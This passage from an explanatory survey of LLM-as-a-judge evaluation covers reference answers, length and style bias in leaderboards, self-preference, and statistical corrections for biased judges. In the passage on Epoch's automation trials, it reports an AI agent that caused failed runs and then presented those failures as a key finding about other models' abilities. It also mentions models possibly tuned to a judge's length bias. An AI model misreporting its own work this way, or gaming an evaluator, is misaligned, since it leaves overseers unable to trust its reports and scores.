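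*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the same leniency, with judges recognising correct answers well but incorrect ones poorly. This helps weak models most. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 86%, and one that is right 40% of the time scores 68%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 18.

Judges without a reference are not always lenient, however. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats such a judge as a model that solves the question itself and checks whether the two answers agree. Let c be the share of questions it solves correctly and k the number of possible answers. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, then

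$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) = c, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

With four options and c = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so it is more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found both kinds of judge. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, and computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. The model Qwen3 14B answered each question in six ways, once from memory and five times with help from a search system. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right.

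Claude Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.982 when it had the computed answers and 0.557 when it didn't. Giving it up to eight passages from the literature instead of the answers raised kappa only to 0.576, because a few passages cannot establish a median over hundreds of devices. Without the computed answers, Claude agreed with the computed result on 84.9% of answers, but a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed on 79.6%.

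Without the key, Claude rejected 30.7% of right answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones, which roughly fits the solving model. Two smaller judges were far more lenient, with Qwen3 14B accepting 45.7% of wrong answers and Qwen3 8B accepting 58.0%. Both ranked the answers from memory first of the six sets, although that set was the worst, with only 4.2% right. This is probably because the judges' mistakes were not independent of the mistakes in the answers. Qwen3 14B had written all the answers, so it was checking the ones from memory against the same memory.

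Claude was lenient too when the answers came from database queries. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong ones and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. After Han and colleagues showed it the queries and their results, its estimate fell to 52.2%. This was close to the true figure because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones.

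### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference only helps if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question whose correct answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, they substituted either a plausible rival, Jens Lehmann, or a random name from the same dataset, Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They also prepared one full-sentence answer for the original name and one for the replacement, and the judge graded both against each reference. An answer counted as correct whenever it matched the reference supplied, so the judge needed no knowledge of football.

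The experiment covered 13 judges and four sets of questions. The table shows how far accuracy fell when a false reference replaced the original, as a range across the four sets.

| Judge | Random replacement (points) | Plausible replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 to 59.8 | 0.2 to 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 to 48.7 | 8.4 to 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.0 to 49.3 | 1.4 to 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 1.9 to 13.8 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
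| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0.0 to 1.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell most on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2%, so it accepted answers contradicting the reference more often than answers matching it.

The judges' own knowledge seems to explain these failures. The fall almost disappeared when the false reference was the answer the judge would have given. The fall was larger when the replacement was a famous person and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts.

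Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are no safer. Qwen2.5 32B was more affected than the 7B version, which supports this conclusion for model size. The results for newer reasoning models do not support it, since GPT-5 followed even absurd references almost every time. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. On SciQ with random replacements, a firmer instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's fall from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking for written reasoning increased it to 66.2.

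Ignoring the reference is a fault in this experiment, but it would be useful if the reference were wrong. Krumdick and colleagues edited their human references so that the final answers were wrong but the style was unchanged. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa was 0.21 with these false references and 0.46 with none. Some judges noticed the mistake and overruled the reference. Overall, an unrelated reference did less harm than a slightly wrong one, so judges seem to resist obvious errors more than subtle ones.

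Newer judges also follow plausible mistakes in reference answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Official solutions made the marks more accurate. False solutions made them less accurate but left the rank order of the answers intact. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) changed one value in references used to check the inputs that a model sends to software tools. Four judges' acceptance of correct values then fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks.

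Subtle errors in reference answers are the most likely to survive review, as the faulty keys in Humanity's Last Exam did. A judge that follows its reference will carry those errors into the scores.

### References that a model writes

When a model writes the reference answers, its errors can mislead the judge. MT-Bench gave its judge GPT-4's solutions to the mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 solutions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. The problem is worst when the judge writes its own reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, using its own answer as the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues also found that using self-written references increased self-preference.

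Having a person check the model's reference answers removes most of the problem. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa across the five judges was 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers as references and 0.69 with human-written ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so correct references may work about as well whether a model or a person wrote them, but an expert still has to check the model's answers.

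Unverified references can help if the model that wrote them is stronger than the judge. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 weaker judges GPT-4o's answers as references on five sets of answer pairs, most of them without a single right answer. The judges chose the same winner as people 79.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a basic prompt without a reference. Better instructions account for part of that gain, since the judges reached 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference. They reached only 74.0% with a reference and an older prompt that gave little guidance on how to use it.

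The weakest judges gained most from the references. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%. When judges wrote their own references, the average was 73.3%, barely higher than with the basic prompt. A tester who already uses the strongest available judge has no stronger model to write the references. Shi and colleagues improved frontier judges on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, but they used references that people had edited.

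References were also used in training, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 of them for about $40. Llama 3 8B used these references to compare its own answers, then learned to produce the kind it had preferred. It scored 58.7 on Arena-Hard, a test judged by a model, compared with 53.8 when it had judged its answers without references.

Weaker references from GPT-4o-mini raised the Arena-Hard score from 41.7 to 58.3 but the AlpacaEval score only from 42.6 to 44.4. The Arena-Hard judge was GPT-4o, which is closely related to the model that wrote the references. Some of the larger gain may therefore be preference leakage, where the trained model learns a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

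### References adapted from the answer

A fixed reference is less useful when a task has many good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RevisEval*, give the example of ending a story about a two-year-old who is eating an apple. In a person's ending, someone chokes at a party, and in a model's ending, a boy drops apples he brought from class. The endings have little in common, but that difference does not show which is better written.

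RevisEval instead has a model revise the answer under test and uses the improved version as the reference. The judge can then see how much the answer needed to change. For a pair of answers, the system picks one at random to revise and uses the other as guidance. The table shows the rank correlation between GPT-4's grades and human grades, multiplied by 100.

| Task | No reference | Human reference | RevisEval |
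|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.0 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Translation | 43.4 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Text from data | 49.5 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| Story endings | 33.3 | 24.9 | 35.3 |

The human reference improved the judging of translations but clearly worsened the judging of stories. RevisEval avoided that harm, but it was only about two points better than using no reference. It also isn't always better than a plain model-written reference. On LLMBar, GPT-4's accuracy was 79.0% with RevisEval, 79.9% with its own direct answer as the reference, and 72.6% with no reference.

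Revision is also weak on factual questions, because any error the reviser misses stays in the reference and appears to confirm the answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* reports better results, averaged over judges, with references derived from the full history of the task.

For judging summaries, the original article is more useful than a reference summary written by a person. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well a judge finds errors in news summaries. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 when the judge had only a correct reference summary and 0.565 when it had neither the reference nor the article, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the gain in precision from the article. The judge may have treated acceptable differences between the reference and the summary under review as errors.

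References can be too narrow even for short factual answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging of 624 answers passed five wrong answers and failed 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with such a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

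### Which questions need a human reference

Human references are most valuable for questions that have one right answer but that no available model, including the judge, can answer reliably. The lease calculation is such a question for many models. If the answer can be computed from records, as with the solar cells, a program can produce the reference instead of a person.

A tester can't tell which questions the judge gets wrong without already having the answers. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, so about 51 of the 160 needed a better reference than its own answer, but someone had to check all 160 to find them. Kranti and Vajjala recommend first comparing the judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample. If the verdicts rarely differ, the tester has some grounds for leaving references out of the rest.

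A human reference still helps a judge on questions it can answer, but less than on questions it can't, and a model's answer that a person has verified helps nearly as much. The case for a human reference is weakest for stories and essays. Yeadon and colleagues found that marking guidance did not bring the models' ranking of 55 sets of physics essays closer to the human ranking, although uncertainty in the human marks limits what that comparison can show.

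## Observed rankings: how judge bias moves models up and down

A judge's bias changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Suppose models A, B and C deserve average grades of 8.0, 7.7 and 7.0. One judge adds half a point to every answer. Another adds a full point to any answer with bullet points, which appear in 20% of A's answers, 70% of B's and 60% of C's.

| Model | Deserved grade | Half a point for every answer | One point for bullet points |
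|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| B | 7.7 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| C | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

Both judges score half a point too high on average. The first leaves the order intact, but the second puts B ahead of A because it gives B a bonus 0.5 points larger than A's, and A's lead is only 0.3. The second judge also gives C 0.4 points more than A, but C stays behind because it trails A by a full point. A bonus that both answers receive also cancels out in pairwise comparisons.

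In a real ranking nobody knows the deserved grades, so researchers try to estimate a judge's bias from its verdicts or compare its ranking with one based on human votes.

### AlpacaEval's correction for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did both in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval scores a model by its win rate against a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. At the time, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also judged the comparisons.

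Testers could change a model's score a lot just by asking for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The low score may be partly deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. But asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that an older GPT-4 scored with its ordinary prompt. Automatic judges have also given high scores to answers with no real content.

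Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. For each model m and the baseline b, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and θ is a model's general strength. L is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so the first few extra paragraphs count for more than later ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty γ of each instruction x, because the baseline may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks.

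The corrected score is the average predicted win probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model's θ is 0.6 below the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises the predicted win rate from 35% to 50%.

The correction changed the ranking considerably. An open model from Snorkel, built on Mistral, had led Claude 3 Opus 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers almost twice as long. After the correction, it trailed 30.0% to 40.4%. A version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places. Open models trained on preference ratings fell the most, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, tuned them to the judge's bias toward long answers.

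The number of places a model moves is a poor measure of the bias. Guanaco 13B lost only half a point but fell 12 places, because scores near the bottom are close together. One of the Samba models gained 4.5 points and kept the same rank.

Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's human votes. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical disagreement, calculated from the standard formula for rank correlation, fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The evidence that the correction caused the improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

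Asking a model for more or less detail still changed its corrected score, but by much less than before. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also created a new way to cheat. Under a simple version of it, the score for manipulated GPT-4 answers rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ cut this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

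Length was the only bias the regression removed. In a further test, three judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) ranked five models in the same order, but the gaps differed. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo judged, by 15.1 when Opus judged and by 2.0 when Mistral Large judged. The order stayed the same because the models were far enough apart. If GPT-4 Turbo had put Opus only five points ahead of Mistral Large, the same 5.7-point shift would have put Mistral Large ahead when Mistral Large judged.

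### Length and formatting in human votes

People also reward style. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, reports in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the ranking by human votes changed when it corrected for length and markdown. The group offers style as the explanation for GPT-4o-mini's surprisingly high rank and Claude's surprisingly low one.

A correction of this kind adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

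$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \beta d)}}$$

where d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as extra length, and β is its effect on voters. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the style term accounts for 0.25 of that. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. A still leads, but by much less.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later extension that adds emoji count and a five-step tone scale, from very negative to very positive. The site's operators had noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally and wanted to know whether this helped those models win votes.

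These regressions can separate style from strength only where a model's style varies from answer to answer. If one model always used headings and its only rival never did, the votes would fit equally well with strong answers and no preference for headings, or with weak answers and a strong preference for them. Even when style varies, a model may write more on the questions it knows most about. The regression then attributes the effect of knowledge to length, and the correction would remove some of the model's deserved lead. Arena acknowledges this difficulty for tone, which may be correlated with the quality of an answer, and calls its analysis observational. The experiments that padded answers without adding facts avoid the problem, but they can't show how much padding real models use.

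A voter's taste for formatting may also not be a bias, depending on what the ranking is supposed to show. Clear layout is part of what people like in an answer, so an uncorrected ranking is better for showing which answers they prefer. Layout is a distraction when the aim is to show which model knows more, and a corrected ranking is better for that. It is therefore useful to publish both.

A judge can agree closely with human voters and still be a poor guide to accuracy, because voters also reward length and can miss errors. AlpacaEval's ranking moved closer to Arena's after the effect of length was removed, even though Arena's voters favor longer answers, probably because GPT-4 Turbo favored them more than the voters did. Comparison with Arena would not reveal this bias in a judge that favored long answers exactly as much as the voters do. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd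 workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that the ratings were too lenient on factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

### Agreement among models of similar strength

A correlation of 0.98 can also hide disagreement about models that are close together. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured agreement with Arena using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of zero means the rankings agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance.

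They then repeated the calculation using only pairs whose scores differed by less than the improvement that papers typically report, which is two points for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and half a point for MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | τ, all pairs | Same order (%) | τ, close pairs | Same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.869 | 93 | 0.196 | 60 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 0.815 | 91 | 0.319 | 66 |
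| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 89 | 0.207 | 60 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 89 | 0.349 | 67 |

Length control improved agreement over the whole ranking, but the corrected version did no better on close pairs. The two figures for close pairs cover different sets of models, so they don't show that the correction reduced agreement. Still, given these figures, a two-point gain on either version is weak evidence of progress. According to Xu, Gaur and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on training models from preferences reported results only from AlpacaEval.

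Noise may explain much of the fall. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as high as 1.8 points, so even an unbiased judge would often put two close models in the wrong order. Human rankings have errors too. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by using only pairs of models whose confidence intervals on Arena did not overlap. Agreement still declined sharply as the models became more similar, so uncertainty in the human votes can't be the whole explanation. The result does not show whether the judges' remaining errors were noise or bias.

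Gao and colleagues also varied the parts of an automatic ranking one at a time, which shows what each contributes. Arena-Hard's developers had credited its close agreement with people to its carefully selected questions, but it also differed from AlpacaEval in asking the judge for a five-point verdict instead of a simple choice. In the controlled comparison, the questions improved agreement every time, while the five-point verdict reduced it in almost every case.

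With the same number of judge calls, strong judges did slightly better grading one answer at a time, while weaker judges did considerably better with pairwise comparisons. The open model Llama 3.1 70B reached a correlation of 0.93 with Arena using pairwise comparisons on Arena-Hard's questions, about as good as the standard AlpacaEval procedure with GPT-4 as judge.

The method of combining verdicts mattered less. With pairwise verdicts, Bradley-Terry and the plain win rate gave mostly the same order, as expected when every model is compared with the same opponents on the same questions. For single grades, the ordinary average was not always the best choice.

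Gao and colleagues also found that the judges most accurate on individual answers did not always produce the best rankings. This can happen because a few errors that all favour one model can change the order, while a larger number spread evenly across the models leaves it intact.

The choice of reference model can distort a ranking even when people do the judging. Xu, Gaur and colleagues took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models and ranked the models by their win rates against a single reference model, as AlpacaEval does. They tried each of the ten most common models as the reference, and the correlation with Arena's official ranking was below 0.6 every time. One reason is that a very strong reference beats nearly every other model, so win rates against it barely distinguish the weaker ones. They advise choosing a reference close in ability to the models under test. Sparse data probably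 lowered the correlations as well, because 55,000 votes over 2,016 possible pairs average only about 27 per pair.

### Models that write and grade their own test

A tester can save the cost of writing questions and grading answers by having one model do both. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote a text graded its translations.

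Each model ranked itself first when averaged over the four languages, though at most one of them can be right. The researchers measured this bias by subtracting a model's average rank on the other two models' tests from its average rank on its own. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the others', so it gave itself an advantage of 0.55 places.

They also separated the two roles. They isolated the effect of writing the test by grading with an independent translation metric, and the effect of grading by using texts that people had written.

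| Model | Advantage from writing the test (places) | Advantage from grading (places) | Advantage from doing both (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The figures support two separate sources of bias, writing the test and grading it, better than they support a rule for combining them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the combined effect was larger than the sum of the parts only for Claude. Doing both jobs gave all three models a larger advantage than writing the test alone, but it gave Gemini and GPT-4.1 a smaller advantage than grading alone. These comparisons are rough because the averages for grading may cover different languages from the others.

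A model benefits from writing the test because it tends to produce texts that suit it. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's contained heavy repetition, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than its rivals did. The advantage was smaller on the 50 most varied of 200 texts than on the 50 least varied. It fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. These figures cover only the effect of writing the test, not of judging it, so a tester who uses varied texts still needs a different judge.

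The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. In translations from English into Bemba or Aymara, the bias moved no model by more than 0.15 places. In a second experiment with open-ended chat questions, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English or Korean. GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba, so using a widely spoken language does not eliminate self-preference in every model.

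The ground truth here is only the opinion of the other two models, which may also be biased. The case is clearer when the models under test differ greatly in strength. The same three models tested Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B in Bemba, and all ranked them in that order. The biases were too small to overcome the gaps in strength, as with model C in the first example.

### Human work in the same ranking

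A bias that favours all models equally doesn't change their order, but it can still move them above a person. In the first example, a person whose work deserved 8.3 would come first. If a judge added half a point to everything a model wrote, model A would rise from 8 to 8.5 and overtake the person. This matters for tests such as GDPval that compare models with professionals.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its daily work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. If models had graded this work, their scores might have hidden the shortfall, because judges in the older experiments on self-preference favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a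 human.

Epoch's staff set the standard, so some of the difference between people and models may reflect Epoch's house style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had made a simple one. Another organisation might have minded less. Other faults had nothing to do with taste. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

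## Statistical theory: correcting a biased judge with few human labels

Extra verdicts from a biased judge reduce noise but not bias, so they only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong win rate. The order of the models can be wrong too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can completely reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers are used as the key. Two stronger models get the same 80 right. Of the other 20, one model gets 5 right and the other gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But on those 20 questions the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives the models 95 and 85. Adding more questions of the same kind would not correct the order.

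To correct the result, the tester needs some human verdicts. The simplest way to use them is to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Solving for the true win rate

Let p be the true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons that people would award to the model. Suppose the judge recognises true wins with probability a and true losses with probability b. It reports a win either when it recognises a true win or when it mistakes a true loss for a win, so the observed win rate is

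$$w = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{w + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

If p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the observed win rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Putting 0.60 into the second formula gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, the true value of p.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and shows that the bias can go either way. The judge in the example overestimates true scores below 0.75 and underestimates those above it, so a model with a true score of 0.95 gets 0.87.

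The denominator, a + b − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A biased judge shrinks the true differences between models by this factor. The correction stretches them back, and stretches the random error with them. Let N be the number of judge verdicts, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of true wins and true losses that people have labelled to estimate a and b. The variance of the corrected win rate is then approximately

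$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(a+b-1)^2}\left(\frac{w(1-w)}{N} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1}\right)$$

More judge verdicts shrink only the first term in the brackets. The other two depend on the number of human labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 0.1 with this judge. However, the observed score in their example is 0.3, which corrects to zero, and they cut the interval off at zero, which narrows it. For a true win rate of 0.5, their formula requires about 640 labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Without the judge, 384 human labels on a random sample of comparisons would be enough. The correction therefore saves human work in this example only if the same 640 labels can be used for at least two models.

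Correction is more attractive when the judge is accurate and a small set of labels can serve a very large job. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Even small error rates matter when similar pairs are rare. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.1%. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the 65,704 pairs.

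### When error rates differ between models

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that human labels on one model's answers can correct a judge's scores for another model if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is actually correct. The labelled model may then be much stronger or weaker than the one under test. The correction fails if the judge detects one model's faults less reliably than the other's.

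Suppose models A and B each deserve to win 50% of comparisons against the same opponent. For A, the judge has the error rates given above. B writes more persuasively, so the judge correctly labels only 50% of its losses instead of 70%. B's observed win rate is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and correcting it with A's error rates gives 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. A's observed rate is 0.60, which the same correction reduces to 0.50. The correction therefore widens B's false lead from 10 percentage points to 17.

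Error rates can also change with the opponent. In *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2, an old model, with other text generators on stories and summaries. One of their judges, Gemini 1.0 Pro, recognised 76% to 80% of the true wins on one side but only 43% to 53% on the other. The researchers suggest that a judge easily recognises the usual wins of a much stronger model but overlooks the cases where the weaker one did better.

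*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the resulting error on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with an answer key that gives the true scores. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead with each of two judges. The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average verdict without estimating its error rates.

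| Method | Mistral Large as judge (points) | Gemma 4 31B as judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models made the error larger, and the confidence intervals wrongly excluded a lead for Gemma 3. Using separate error rates removed much of the bias, but because J was so close to zero, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct winner but overstated the lead. With such weak judges, its estimate depends mostly on the human labels, so an unrepresentative labelled sample may explain the overstatement.

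In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and J did not differ significantly between them. Shared error rates still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded a tie. So a tester can't rely on J alone to show that sharing is safe. Fiedler still recommends reporting J for each model, since a large difference is a clear warning. But measuring J requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving in labels that sharing was meant to provide. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that allows the error rates to vary between groups of outputs.

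### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the tester first averages the judge's verdicts over many comparisons. People then label a small random sample, and the tester adds the average difference between the human verdict and the judge's verdict on that sample. Write y for a human verdict and z for the judge's verdict on the same comparison, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With N comparisons that only the judge has seen and n that people have also labelled, the estimate is

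$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - z_j)$$

and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-z)}{n}$$

Suppose the judge from the earlier example picks a model in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. In another 200 comparisons, people give the model 104 wins (52%) and the judge gives it 122 (61%). The average difference, human minus judge, is −0.09, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51.

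With p = 0.5, this judge misses a true win in 5% of comparisons and reports a false one in 15%. The variance of y − z is therefore 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the variance of z is 0.24. The standard error is the square root of 0.24/10,000 + 0.19/200, or 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points using the 200 human labels alone.

The estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the labelled comparisons are a random sample of the ones being scored. Scoring a new model therefore requires new labels. The method corrects the judge only toward the labellers' verdicts, so if labellers reward long answers, as Arena's voters do, that preference remains in the corrected score.

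If the judge is poor, adding its verdicts can make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\right)$$

This version starts from the human average and adjusts it if the judge scored the labelled sample differently from the rest. In the example, the judge gave the model 61% on the labelled sample and 60% elsewhere, so the sample was probably slightly favourable to the model. The best weight for this one-point difference is about 0.61, which lowers the human figure from 52% to 51.4%. The standard error falls to 2.8 points, so the 200 labels are as informative as 316 would be without the judge.

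With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, PPI++ saves a share of human labels equal to ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts. Here ρ² is 0.375, so an interval 0.1 wide takes 240 human labels with PPI++, compared with 384 without a judge and about 640 with the error-rate correction. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than error-rate correction.

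A judge must agree with humans often to save a large share of the human labels. For two evenly matched models and a judge equally good at recognising wins and losses, the share saved is ρ² = (2g − 1)², where g is the share of verdicts on which judge and human agree. Agreement of 80%, roughly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4, saves 36% of the labels, and 90% agreement would save 64%.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

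Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels any correction could save when the model under test is at least as good as its judge, as is usual when evaluating the strongest new models. They proved that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, provided that every verdict is either right or wrong and people label a random sample. The theorem also treats the judge as a black box, so the method cannot use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will fail.

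They then suppose that the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. In that case ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

The reason is that a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and also flags 100 right ones by mistake. Half of the flagged answers are then wrong, and people still have to find out which. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. If the judge misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, it saves only 20%. The saving approaches half only when the model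 makes very few mistakes and the judge misses none of them.

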